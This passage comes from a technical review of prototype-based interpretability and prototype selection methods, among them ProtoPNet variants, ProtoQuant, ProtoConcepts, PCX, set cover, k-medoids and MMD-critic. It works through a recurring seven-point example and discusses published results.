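| ProtoSolo, cars | 0.99 | 0.01 | 89.1% | 89.5% |

Peng and colleagues conclude that prototypes stay closely tied to real image features even without replacement. The numbers for ProtoSolo support this, but those for ProtoPNet give much weaker support, because ProtoPNet scores patches by distance rather than direction. Under its formula, a patch at a distance of 1.36 scores 0.43, while an exact match scores 9.2. The training patch shown to illustrate a prototype would therefore hardly count as similar to it.

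Each ProtoSolo prototype is a 7 by 7 map of where one of the network's 64 channels responds in an image, rather than a representation of an image patch. The network compares this map with the maps of all 64 channels for a new image and keeps the best match. A high score therefore shows that some channel responds to the new image in the places the prototype records, but the two images may have different things there.

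### Codebook entries

Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoQuant*, leave the image network itself untouched and learn only a codebook, which is a fixed list of vectors in its embedding space. Training assigns each patch embedding z to the closest entry c by cosine similarity and then moves the entries to reduce

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{z} \lVert z - c_{q(z)} \rVert^2$$

where q(z) is the entry assigned to z and N is the number of patches. For a given assignment, the best position for an entry is the average of its patches, so an entry is close to a k-means centre. Training on this loss doesn't use the class labels. A second stage then learns how much each entry counts towards each class, with no negative weights allowed.

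Because the codebook ignores labels, one entry can stand for patches from several classes. For the seven points, the best positions for two k-means centres, without labels, are 1 and 6.75, and the second centre represents all of B together with the A at 9. With three centres, the best positions are 1, 6 and 9, which separates B from that A. Janusz and colleagues present this sharing as an advantage. To explain why their model recognised a daisy, they show each important entry through its four nearest training patches, which may come from different classes.

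They describe their prototypes as grounded in the training data, but the grounding is weaker than in ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's projection makes each prototype equal to a training patch, while their loss only pulls an entry towards its patches.

Leaving the image network unchanged helps ProtoQuant keep most of the network's accuracy. On bird photographs, ProtoQuant reached 87.6 per cent, compared with 88.4 for the same network without prototypes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and which most prototype networks can't handle, it reached 77.9 per cent with one standard network. The original network scored 80.9 per cent, and an earlier prototype method scored 67.8.

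It also changed its answers less when the researchers altered parts of the images. Its accuracy fell by 1.7 points with a convolutional network, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet. The codebook may not explain all of this difference, because the underlying network was also more accurate to begin with, and Janusz and colleagues suggest that this network already filters out background noise. The activations of the prototypes changed by 6.8 on the benchmark's scale, compared with 23.7 for ProtoPNet but only 3.4 for TesNet, another prototype network.

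The entries are also not clearly easier to interpret. Purity, which measures how consistently a prototype matches the same human-labelled bird part, was 0.47 for ProtoQuant and 0.46 for ProtoPNet. It was 0.93 for PIP-Net, which retrains the image network and uses a finer grid of patches.

ProtoQuant's codebook also spreads the evidence for each class over many entries. Accuracy was 87.8 per cent when each class could use every entry, but 67.2 per cent when it could use only its ten most important. Further training after the cut raised accuracy to 86.1 per cent, so ProtoQuant needs that training to give short explanations without losing much accuracy.

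### One prototype, several patches

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several patches for each prototype, to make clear which shared feature the prototype stands for. In its method, ProtoConcepts, a prototype is a ball in embedding space. A patch outside the ball gets the usual score for its distance to the centre. All patches inside the ball get the same score as a patch on its surface.

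On the line, a ball with its centre at 1 and a radius of 1 contains 0, 1 and 2. With ProtoPNet's formula, all three score 0.69. Because the model treats them as equally good matches, any of them can illustrate the prototype without projection or the error that comes from showing a nearest neighbour. But the model can no longer distinguish between cases inside the ball, and any ball that holds all of A, from 0 to 9, also holds all of B.

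The balls need to contain training patches, so one term in the loss draws several of a class's balls, not just the closest one, towards the patches of each training image. Another term keeps the radii small. After training, the method removes any ball that contains no training patch, because there would be no patch to display for it.

The starting radius can greatly affect how many balls contain any patches. In one bird network with 202 prototypes, a starting radius of 4 left only about 61 balls with patches, and removing the empty ones cut accuracy from 85.4 to 81.5 per cent. With a radius of 4.5, 188 balls contained patches, and removing the rest hardly changed accuracy. With a radius of 5, all 202 contained patches. Ma and colleagues warn that balls can also become so large that their patches have little in common. With suitable radii, the modified networks were about as accurate as the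 originals. For example, with one underlying network, the modified ProtoPNet reached 80.7 per cent and the original 80.1.

In their hummingbird example, ProtoPNet explains why it classified a photograph as a male ruby-throated hummingbird by displaying a patch with a red throat, and most people would assume that the red colour is what matters. The ball in the modified network contains patches with red throats and patches with grey ones, so it seems to represent something broader about the grey head and how it meets the body. The two networks were trained separately, so the ball doesn't prove what ProtoPNet's patch represents, but it does show how easily people can read a single patch too narrowly.

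Ma and colleagues also asked online participants to identify which of two classes the model had predicted from the visual explanations alone. Participants were right 62.1 per cent of the time with several patches and 51.5 per cent with single patches; guessing would give 50 per cent. The difference was statistically significant, but the test used only ten images.

Several images can misrepresent a prototype, depending on how they are chosen. *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026), which studies the visual brain, illustrates each prototype with 20 images that activate it strongly. An optional step first groups the candidates with a separate image model and keeps images that share a visual theme. This makes the images easier to interpret, but some of their consistency comes from the filter, and a prototype that responds to two unrelated things could look as if it responded to one. The risk is smaller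 in ProtoConcepts because the ball determines which patches qualify, although someone still has to pick a few for display.

### Prototypes of a prediction strategy

All of these prototypes stand for inputs or parts of inputs. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, build prototypes of the way a model reaches its answers. In their method, prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a prototype might be the strategy of recognising a flamingo by its feathers, its red colour and the water around it. PCX is post hoc and has four steps:

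1. Choose a layer of the network and treat each neuron in it as a concept. Cropped images for which the neuron mattered most show a person what the concept is.
2. For every training image of a class, compute how much each concept contributed to the score for that class. Dreyer and colleagues mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the neurons of each layer in proportion to their contributions. The result is a list of numbers, the concept relevance vector ν.
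3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the relevance vectors of each class. A Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread, and a mixture adds up several of them. Each one is a prototype.
4. For a new prediction, compute its own relevance vector and compare it with the prototypes.

The mixture for class k is

$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k \, \mathcal{N}(\nu; \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

where μ is the mean of a prototype, Σ its covariance, which describes how the concepts vary together, and λ its share of the class. The log-likelihood log p^k(ν) measures how ordinary the prediction is for the class. The deviation from a prototype says what is unusual about it:

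$$\Delta_i^k(\nu) = \nu - \mu_i^k$$

A large positive entry means the model relied on a concept more than usual, and a large negative entry means it relied on the concept less than usual. In the flamingo example, the prediction depends heavily on water and little on red, because the bird is paler than most and stands in a lot of water. A list of important concepts would include water but would not show that its weight was unusual.

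To see why the spread matters, suppose the line measured the relevance of one concept and each class had a single Gaussian, with mean 3 and standard deviation 3.5 for A, and mean 6 and standard deviation 0.8 for B. A prediction at 8.4 is closer to B's mean, but it is more than five times as likely under A, whose cases vary much more. If A had a second Gaussian for the case at 9 alone, its standard deviation would be zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that covariance estimates become unstable with little data.

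A mean relevance vector usually doesn't belong to any image, so PCX displays the closest training image. This brings back the error of showing a neighbour instead of the prototype itself. However, PCX measures deviation from the true mean, so the concepts it marks as overused or underused don't depend on which image it displays.

### How well PCX describes a model's strategies

Dreyer and colleagues tested the prototypes on three networks trained on ImageNet. To measure what they call coverage, they took eight classes from the same animal family, such as eight kinds of terrier, and checked how often the likelihood assigned a new prediction to the right class. To test outlier detection, they checked whether predictions from five other classes of that family got lower likelihoods. The table gives coverage as a percentage, with chance at 12.5. The outlier score is the percentage probability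 that the method ranks an outlier as less likely than a known case, with chance at 50. Each cell gives the results for VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, averaged over layers.

| What the prototypes are built from | Coverage | Outlier detection |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance, Gaussian mixture | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 |
| Relevance, k-means centres | 55.7, 62.8, 66.9 | 69.0, 76.7, 77.6 |
| Highest activation, Gaussian mixture | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 |

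Switching from activation to relevance accounts for most of the improvement. Activation measures how strongly a neuron responds, including responses that don't affect the answer, which relevance excludes. Using a Gaussian mixture instead of plain centres adds a few points, and the gain is larger for outliers when there are few prototypes.

The method also did well at detecting images of things entirely different from those the network was trained on. With networks trained on birds, its likelihoods separated birds from scenes, textures and other objects with an average score of 98.0, while the best of three methods designed for this task scored 92.0. With networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, one of those three methods did slightly better on average.

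When Dreyer and colleagues used more prototypes per class, coverage, outlier detection and sparseness (how few concepts each prototype relies on) improved. But the prototypes became less stable, meaning that the results agreed less when the prototypes were refitted on different subsets of the data.

They measured faithfulness by switching off concepts, starting with those ranked most important in the nearest prototype, and recording how far the class score dropped. Faithfulness did not change significantly with the number of prototypes over the whole sequence of removals, but it rose with more prototypes when only the top 10 per cent of concepts were removed. A closer prototype seems to be better for identifying the first few concepts, while a broad one works as well or better further down the list.

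Extra prototypes can also separate strategies that a single prototype blends. A single prototype for "fireboat" showed boats spraying water, while several prototypes separated boats that spray from boats that don't. Other prototypes revealed mistakes in ImageNet, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat" and buses labelled "passenger car", a class meant for railway carriages.

The PCX prototype for the "carton" class exposed a problem that the method's likelihood cannot detect. The prototype's most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covers many of the training photographs. A prediction that relies on the watermark would therefore have a high likelihood, which means only that the network reached its answer in its usual way. A person has to look at the prototype to notice that the network wrongly relies on the watermark.

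Dreyer and colleagues found that photographs of cats sitting in cartons formed a cluster far from that prototype. The network had used cat features as evidence for "carton" and was highly confident in its answers, so these photographs could be flagged by their low likelihood but not by the network's confidence. When they fitted eight prototypes, one of them represented the cats. A cat in a carton would then count as ordinary too, just as the case at 9 stops being a criticism once it becomes a prototype.

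## Coverage as a distance limit: a prototype near every case

To decide whether the case at 9 needs its own prototype, one first has to say when a prototype covers a case. Bien and Tibshirani use a distance limit, ε. A prototype covers every case less than ε away from it, and the region within that limit is its ball. They want a set of prototypes to meet three demands:

1. Every case has a prototype of its own class within ε.
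2. No case has a prototype of another class within ε.
3. There are as few prototypes as possible.

These demands can conflict. When ε is 2.5, the only A case close enough to cover 9 is 9 itself, but its ball also contains the B case at 7. Bien and Tibshirani therefore assign a penalty to each failure and look for the set of prototypes with the lowest total penalty.

### The price of each failure

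They write the problem as an integer program, which means that some of the unknowns have to be whole numbers:

$$\min \; \sum_i \xi_i + \sum_i \eta_i + \lambda \sum_{j,l} \alpha_j^{(l)}$$

subject, for every case i, to

$$\sum_{j:\, x_i \in B(x_j)} \alpha_j^{(y_i)} \ge 1 - \xi_i, \qquad \sum_{\substack{j:\, x_i \in B(x_j) \\ l \ne y_i}} \alpha_j^{(l)} \le \eta_i$$

Here α_j^(l) is 1 if case x_j is a prototype of class l and 0 otherwise, B(x_j) is the ball around x_j, and y_i is the class of case x_i. The nonnegative slack variables ξ and η measure the failures. ξ_i is 1 if no prototype of the case's own class covers it, and η_i is the number of prototypes of other classes that do. Each prototype also adds λ to the objective being minimized. Bien and Tibshirani usually set λ to 1/n, where n is the number of cases, so that the number of prototypes matters only between sets that otherwise do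 equally well.

For the seven points, λ is 1/7. With ε at 1.5, prototypes 1 and 6 leave 9 uncovered, and the objective to be minimized is 1 + 2/7, or about 1.29. Adding 9 as a prototype lowers it to 3/7, or about 0.43. With ε at 2.5, prototypes 1 and 6 still give 1.29, but adding 9 raises the objective to 1.43, because 9 would also cover the case at 7, which belongs to another class. The best solution therefore leaves 9 uncovered.

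This is stricter than the nearest-prototype rule requires. With prototypes at 1, 6 and 9, the rule classifies all seven cases correctly, since 7 is closer to 6 than to 9, but the program still penalizes the wrong coverage. This penalty lets the problem split into a separate one for each class, because the amount a prototype adds to the objective doesn't depend on the other classes' prototypes.

### Set cover and the greedy algorithm

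The program extends the set cover problem, which is to find the fewest sets in a given collection that together contain every point. Here the sets are the balls. Ordinary set cover ignores the labels, so with ε at 2.5 it needs only two prototypes, such as those at 1 and 7, and a B prototype then represents the A at 9. Bien and Tibshirani add a penalty for covering cases of other classes and allow a case to stay uncovered, also with a penalty.

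Set cover is NP-hard, and every known exact algorithm can take impractically long on some large instances. The problem can be much easier when the points lie on a line. *The Distribution of the Domination Number of Class Cover Catch Digraphs* (2008) notes that, in this case, a simple algorithm solves a closely related covering problem in time proportional to the number of points.

For the general problem, Bien and Tibshirani give two approximate methods. One allows fractional choices between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve, and then uses the fractions as probabilities for picking prototypes. They prefer the other, a greedy algorithm, because it takes less computation, always gives the same answer, and puts the prototypes in a natural order. At each step it adds the prototype with the largest gain:

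$$\Delta \text{Obj}(x_j, l) = \Delta\xi(x_j, l) - \Delta\eta(x_j, l) - \lambda$$

$$\Delta\xi(x_j, l) = \Big| X_l \cap \Big( B(x_j) \setminus \bigcup_{x_{j'} \in P_l} B(x_{j'}) \Big) \Big|, \qquad \Delta\eta(x_j, l) = | B(x_j) \cap (X \setminus X_l) |$$

X is the set of all training cases, and X_l is the set of those in class l. Δξ is the number of class l cases that the new prototype would cover for the first time, and Δη is the number of cases from other classes in its ball. The algorithm stops when no candidate has a positive gain. The gains for the seven points are as follows.

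| Candidate | ε = 1.5, λ = 1/7 | ε = 1.5, λ = 1.1 | ε = 2.5, λ = 1/7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for A | 3 − 0 − 1/7 = 2.86 | 3 − 0 − 1.1 = 1.9 | 3 − 0 − 1/7 = 2.86 |
| 6 for B | 3 − 0 − 1/7 = 2.86 | 3 − 0 − 1.1 = 1.9 | 3 − 0 − 1/7 = 2.86 |
| 9 for A | 1 − 0 − 1/7 = 0.86 | 1 − 0 − 1.1 = −0.1 | 1 − 1 − 1/7 = −0.14 |

The algorithm selects 1, 6 and 9 with the first settings and omits 9 with the other two settings. Any λ above 1 rules out a prototype that covers only itself. Cases 0, 1 and 2 tie when ε is 2.5, because each covers the whole low group and the gain depends on how many cases are in a ball but not on how close they are to its centre. The algorithm could therefore present 0 instead of 1 as the typical A.

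Greedy selection can also use more prototypes than necessary. Suppose a single class has cases at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and ε is 1.5. Prototypes at 1 and 4 cover every case. But prototypes at 1, 2 and 4 each cover three cases, so the algorithm may start with 2, and it then needs three prototypes in total.

### Exact solutions

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many practical problems are easier. In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) cite analyses estimating that leading integer-programming solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of faster hardware. They argue that exact solutions, at least for smaller problems, make it possible to check how close a heuristic comes to the optimum.

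The survey restates Bien and Tibshirani's program with only one yes-or-no variable per case, so a case can represent only its own class. The original also lets a case represent another class, which could happen if a case labeled B sat in the middle of a group of As.

Later exact formulations also change what the program optimises. *On the selection of the globally optimal prototype subset for Nearest-Neighbor classification* fixes the number of prototypes and minimises the cost of misclassified training cases. This problem is also NP-hard. With three prototypes on the line, this criterion scores the sets 1, 6, 9 and 2, 7, 9 equally, because both classify all seven cases correctly. With ε at 1.5, Bien and Tibshirani's program scores 1, 6, 9 better, because the other set leaves 0 and 5 uncovered.

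The difference matters because many selection methods are designed to produce an efficient classifier. Bien and Tibshirani say their method keeps cases from the most uniform regions, so *Prototype Selection Using Topological Data Analysis* (2025) is too broad in describing a preference for cases near class boundaries as the central principle of all prototype methods. Cases near a boundary, like some LVQ prototypes, may not be typical of their class.

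*Interpreting clusters via prototype optimization* (Carrizosa Priego, Kurishchenko and colleagues, 2021) applies a similar idea to groups found by a clustering algorithm. Its two models choose prototypes that cover as many members of each cluster and as few non-members as possible. They treat these as separate objectives and also control the rates of both within each cluster, so a user can set limits for a small cluster, whose failures would hardly affect a total over all the data.

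### Handwritten digits

Bien and Tibshirani's main experiment used images of handwritten postal-code digits, with 7,291 for training and 2,007 for testing. They compared images using tangent distance, which largely ignores differences such as stroke thickness or slant, and tried many values of ε. The lowest test error was 2.49 per cent, with 3,372 prototypes. Comparing each test image with all 7,291 training images gave an error of 3.09 per cent.

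They warn that the 2.49 per cent is a biased estimate, because it is the minimum over many values of ε tried on the test images themselves. The two error rates differ by only about 12 test images. They also note that earlier researchers got 2.6 per cent with all the training images, perhaps because of a different implementation of tangent distance. Compared with that figure, the advantage almost disappears. The more reliable finding is that a wide range of ε gave errors similar to those of the full training set with far fewer prototypes.

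The number of prototypes also varied greatly between digits:

| Digit | Training images | Prototypes | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,194 | 493 | 41% |
| 1 | 1,005 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 2 | 731 | 661 | 90% |
| 7 | 645 | 101 | 16% |

Poché and colleagues describe the fixed radius as a way to give large classes several prototypes. In this experiment, the number of prototypes depended more on how much a class varied than on its size. The 1s are the second-largest class but had the fewest prototypes, and the average distance between two 1s was less than half that for any other digit. The first prototype, a 1, covered 986 of the 1,005 images of 1s and wrongly covered only four images of other digits.

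A set of 3,372 images is too long to serve as a summary, and most of them aren't typical of anything. After the first 458 prototypes, each of the remaining 2,914 added only itself to the coverage, like the case at 9 when ε is 1.5. Setting λ above 1 would exclude these isolated cases, but Bien and Tibshirani found that test error kept falling as they lowered λ, so the cases did help classification. A reader who wants a summary can take the first few dozen prototypes, since the greedy order puts those that cover the most first. Bien and Tibshirani display the first 88, each with the number of images it newly covers and the number it wrongly covers.

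### A different radius for each case

Bien and Tibshirani's method closely resembles an earlier one in *Classification Using Class Cover Catch Digraphs* (Priebe, Marchette and DeVinney, 2003). The earlier method builds a digraph, a set of points connected by arrows, with an arrow from each case to every case of its class inside its ball. The prototypes are a small set of cases whose arrows reach all the others in the class. The main difference is that the earlier method adapts the radius to each case.

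*Classification of Imbalanced Data with a Geometric Digraph Family* (Manukyan and Ceyhan, 2019) describes two ways to set a ball's radius. In the "pure" version, a ball can grow until it reaches the nearest case of another class. On the line, the balls around 1, 6 and 9 can have radii of up to 4, 3 and 2, respectively. Every ball covers at least the case at its center and contains no case of another class, so the pure version always covers the whole class, including the A at 9. Its greedy algorithm also guarantees that the number of prototypes is at most the minimum times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the class size.

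To classify a new input, the method divides its distance to each prototype by that prototype's radius. An input at 7.6 is 1.6 from B's prototype at 6 and 1.4 from A's prototype at 9, so the ordinary nearest-prototype rule assigns it to A. Dividing by the radii gives 0.53 for B and 0.70 for A, so the method assigns it to B. An explanation would therefore have to show the radius as well as the prototype, because the prototype that looks closest may not decide the class.

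The pure version tends to overfit, because a single stray case can shrink the balls around it. The second version, the random-walk one, tolerates some errors. For a case x in a class of n cases, with m cases in the other classes, it chooses the radius r that maximises

$$R_x(r) = \frac{m}{n} \, \big| \{ \text{own-class cases within } r \} \big| - \big| \{ \text{other-class cases within } r \} \big|$$

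The factor m/n compensates for unequal class sizes. For the A at 9, a radius of zero scores 0.75 because the ball contains only the case itself. Extending the radius to 2 adds the B at 7 and lowers the score to −0.25, and no larger radius scores higher than a radius of zero. Manukyan and Ceyhan treat a case whose ball has a radius of zero as uncovered, so this version leaves out 9, as Bien and Tibshirani's method does with ε at 2.5. In Manukyan and Ceyhan's tests, this version did better than the pure version when classes overlapped or differed greatly in size. The logarithmic guarantee no longer applies, because the balls change after each choice.

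Bien and Tibshirani defend the fixed radius because adaptive balls can hide variety within a class. Suppose A had another case at −3. With adaptive radii, the ball around 0 could extend up to 5 and cover −3, 0, 1 and 2 with one prototype. With ε fixed at 1.5, the case at −3 would need its own prototype, so a reader would see that A extends that far. The extra prototype adds little to classification, since no B is nearby, but it may be what the reader needs from a description of the data. The fixed radius therefore seems better for explanation, although someone has to choose ε.

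### Minimising total distance instead

One can also fix the number of prototypes and put them as close to the cases as possible. *Representative Selection in Non Metric Datasets* (2015) draws this contrast between methods that start from a distance limit and k-medoids, which starts from a number k. As Lenssen and Schubert (2023), in *Sparse Partitioning Around Medoids*, explain, k-medoids minimises the total distance from each case to its nearest medoid:

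$$TD = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in C_i} d(x, m_i)$$

where C_i is the group of cases nearest to medoid m_i. This problem is also NP-hard. The standard algorithm, PAM, first adds medoids one at a time, each time choosing the case that lowers the total most. It then swaps medoids for other cases as long as a swap lowers the total further.

If class A gets two medoids, the best pair is 1 and 9, with a total distance of 2. Now suppose that eight A cases lie at each of 0, 1 and 2, instead of one. The pair 1 and 9 then has a total of 16, because the eight cases at 0 and the eight at 2 are each 1 away from a medoid. The pair 1 and 2 has a total of only 15, with 8 from the cases at 0 and 7 from the case at 9. Many small reductions in distance within the large group outweigh one long distance, so both medoids go to that group and the case at 9 is 7 away from the nearest one.

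How easily this happens depends on the cost function. *Simple KNN-Based Outlier Detection Achieves Robust Clustering* (2026) describes the three usual ones: k-median adds up the distances, k-means adds up their squares, and k-center takes only the largest distance. If the centres have to be real cases, k-median no longer places one at 9 once there are more than 7 cases at each of 0, 1 and 2, while k-means still does until there are more than 49. With k-center there is always a centre at 9, because it reduces the largest distance from 7 to 1 however many cases lie elsewhere.

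With ε at 1.5 and λ at 1/n, Bien and Tibshirani's method also still selects 9 when the low group grows. This is an advantage if 9 belongs to a real subgroup, but not if someone mislabelled it. The weakness of set cover is that it gives 1 and 9 one prototype each even though 1 now represents 24 cases and 9 represents one, a difference readers couldn't see without Bien and Tibshirani's counts. Methods based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the difference between two distributions, are instead designed to choose prototypes that reflect how common each kind of case is.

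Running k-medoids on each class separately also ignores the other classes. In a simulation by Bien and Tibshirani with three overlapping classes, this produced erratic boundaries, while their own method's boundaries followed the shape of the true ones. The user also has to decide how many prototypes each class gets, although some later methods, such as *A-PETE* (2024), choose the number automatically.

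Lenssen and Schubert combined the two kinds of objective to place electrical substations on a street map, where each building needs a substation within reach and the total cable length should be short. Their algorithm adds medoids until every building is within the limit, then swaps and removes medoids to reduce their number and the total distance. For prototypes, minimising the total distance would break the tie between 0, 1 and 2 in favour of 1, the middle of the low group.

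### What the distance measures

All these methods use only the distances between cases, so Bien and Tibshirani could apply theirs to 1,708 proteins, which are sequences of amino acids rather than lists of measurements. Two proteins counted as close if they shared many short sequences, allowing for a few mismatches. The lowest cross-validation error, measured on data held back from training, was 1.76 per cent, the same as for a support vector machine (a standard classifier) trained on the same similarities. Reaching it took about 870 prototypes, so here too a set that classified well was too large to summarise the data well.

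Changing the distance measure changes which cases are neighbours. On a heart disease data set, Bien and Tibshirani's method kept 6 prototypes and had a test error of 21.1 per cent with Euclidean distance. With the sum of absolute differences between features, it kept 4 and had an error of 13.3 per cent. On a data set of glass fragments, the error was higher with the sum of absolute differences (47.9 per cent) than with Euclidean distance (36.6 per cent).

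A case's distance from a prototype can also be its rank, meaning the number of training cases at least as close to the prototype. Every ball then contains about the same number of cases, however sparse the region. If each ball on the line contains the three nearest cases, 1 still covers the low group and 6 covers B. But the ball around 9 contains 9, 7 and 6, so making 9 a prototype for A would wrongly cover two Bs, and the algorithm leaves it out.

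A distance limit can work poorly when cases have many features. Suppose each case consists of 256 independent numbers, as many as a digit image has pixels, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A case typically lies about 16 from the mean but about 22.6 from another case. With ε at 19, a ball around the mean would contain nearly every case, while a ball around a real case would usually contain only that case. Real images vary in far fewer independent ways, so the effect on them is weaker. Bien and Tibshirani still found that adding k-means centres to the candidates often helps, and they did so for the digits when they used Euclidean distance. Some prototypes may then be blurred averages. A distance suited to the problem, such as tangent distance, can reduce the difficulty while keeping every prototype a real image.

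In *Tree Space Prototypes*, Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016) ran the set-cover method with Euclidean distance and with a distance taken from a random forest. The table gives the number of prototypes, with test accuracy in brackets.

| Data set | Training cases | Euclidean distance | Forest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 90 | 8 (83%) | 26 (97%) |
| Diabetes | 461 | 461 (76%) | 456 (75%) |
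| Glass fragments | 128 | 27 (67%) | 119 (70%) |

The forest distance improved accuracy for the flowers and slightly for the glass, but it needed three to four times as many prototypes. For diabetes, the method with Euclidean distance kept every training case. Bien and Tibshirani had kept only 12 of 512 cases using the same method and the same kind of distance on the diabetes data, with almost the same accuracy, 75.8 per cent.

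Much of this difference probably comes from how each team chose ε. Tan and colleagues tuned it on one held-out fifth of the data. Bien and Tibshirani used ten-fold cross-validation with the one-standard-error rule, which accepts a slightly higher estimated error to get a simpler model. When a wide range of ε gives similar accuracy on a data set, a small change in the estimated errors can change the number of prototypes from a dozen to the whole training set.

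## Matching the distribution and showing what the prototypes miss

A distance limit determines whether each case has a prototype nearby, but doesn't account for how many cases each prototype represents. Another approach picks a set of prototypes whose distribution (how common each kind of case is) matches that of the full data. The best-known method of this kind is MMD-critic, which Kim, Khanna and Koyejo presented in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016). It also picks criticisms, because Kim and colleagues think prototypes alone rarely convey what a complex data set contains.

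### From a kernel to a distance between data sets

A kernel is a function that takes two cases and returns a number for how similar they are. The Gaussian kernel is

$$k(x, y) = \exp(-\gamma \, d(x, y)^2)$$

where d is the distance and γ sets how quickly similarity falls off. With γ at 1, a case has similarity 1 to itself, 0.37 to a case at distance 1, and 0.018 to a case at distance 2. At a distance of 7 the similarity is practically zero. In class A of the seven points, 1 is therefore fairly similar to 0 and 2, while 9 resembles only itself.

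Szabó (2017), in slides with the same title as the paper, explains how a kernel gives a distance between distributions. A kernel implicitly maps each case to a point in another space, often one with infinitely many dimensions. Each data set has an average point in that space, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the distance between two data sets' average points. Ordinary averages can be the same for very different data sets, such as one with all its cases at 3 and one with half at 0 and half at 6. With a Gaussian kernel, the average points coincide only if the distributions are the same.

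Nobody has to compute the points themselves, because the squared distance between the averages depends only on kernel values:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{i,j=1}^{n} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2} \sum_{i,j=1}^{m} k(z_i, z_j)$$

Here the x's are the n cases and the z's are the m prototypes. The first term is the average similarity between two cases, counting each case's similarity to itself. The second is twice the average similarity between a case and a prototype, and the third is the average similarity between two prototypes. If 1 is the only prototype of class A, the terms are 0.344, 0.868 and 1, so the squared MMD is about 0.48. It is 0 if all four cases are prototypes.

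### Relevance minus redundancy

The first term doesn't depend on the prototypes, so MMD-critic leaves it out and looks for the set S that maximises

$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{1}{|S|^2} \sum_{i,j \in S} k(x_i, x_j)$$

In slides on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) calls the first part relevancy and the second redundancy. Prototypes score well if they resemble many cases but not one another. The documentation of DEEL's *MMDCritic* software library quotes a description in which the method picks prototypes that maximise the MMD. The method actually maximises J, and the MMD falls as J rises.

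There are too many possible sets to try them all, so MMD-critic builds the set greedily, adding the case that gives the highest J at each step. These are the scores for class A with one and two prototypes.

| Prototypes | Relevance | Redundancy | J | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | −0.13 | 0.48 |
| 0 (or 2) | 0.69 | 1.00 | −0.31 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 | 0.84 |
| 1 and 9 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
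| 1 and 0 (or 1 and 2) | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The algorithm picks 1 as the first prototype and then adds 9. Although 0 is more relevant than 9, it largely repeats what 1 shows. If the user wants a third prototype, the algorithm adds 0 or 2, for a J of 0.27. The best set of three is 0, 2 and 9, with a J of 0.29, but a greedy algorithm can't reach it because it never removes 1.

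The pair 0 and 2 ties with 1 and 9, even though it has no prototype similar to 9, because it shows how far the low group extends. MMD measures the overall match, so a better fit in one region can offset a gap in another.

*DIVINE* (2021) compares MMD with the facility location function, which rewards a set for being similar to as many cases as possible but doesn't explicitly penalise redundancy. The function usually adds up each case's similarity to its closest prototype. It gives 2.74 for prototypes 1 and 9 and 2.37 for prototypes 0 and 2, so it breaks the tie in favour of covering 9.

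MMD-critic has a "global" version, which ignores the class labels, and a "local" version, which sets the similarity between cases of different classes to zero. On all seven points, both versions choose 1 and 6 first, then 9. These are the same three prototypes that set cover chose with ε at 1.5.

Kim and colleagues tested the method on the postal-code digits that Bien and Tibshirani had used, classifying each test image by its nearest prototype. They report that its errors were similar to or lower than those of Bien and Tibshirani's method and k-medoids, and that the error fell especially fast as the first few prototypes were added. The global version did slightly better than the local one. Jitkrittum notes that the experiment used raw pixels. Bien and Tibshirani got their lowest error with tangent distance, so the comparison may understate how well their method can perform.

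### What the greedy guarantee requires

Kim and colleagues also wanted a limit on how far greedy selection can fall short of the best set. Their argument relies on submodularity, a form of diminishing returns. A score F is submodular if adding a case to a small set always helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one:

$$F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S) \ge F(T \cup \{i\}) - F(T) \quad \text{for } S \subset T, \; i \notin T$$

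For example, the number of cases covered by a set of balls is submodular, because the more balls there are already, the fewer new cases another one can cover.

Nemhauser and colleagues proved in 1978 that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the best possible score if F is submodular, never falls as the set grows, and is 0 for the empty set. Gao (2017), in another set of slides on the paper, adds that no algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee more unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

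Szabó lists four conditions on the kernel that are meant to make J qualify:

1. No similarity is negative.
2. Every case has the same positive similarity k* to itself.
3. Each case's similarities to all the others add up to less than k*.
4. No two cases have a similarity above k*/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3).

Class A meets the first three conditions but fails the fourth, which allows a similarity of at most 1/85, or about 0.012, for four cases. Cases 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.37. This failure alone doesn't rule out submodularity, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The table shows that J isn't submodular, because the return from adding 9 grows when 1 is already in the set. Adding 9 to the empty set changes J by −0.50, while adding it after 1 changes J by +0.32.

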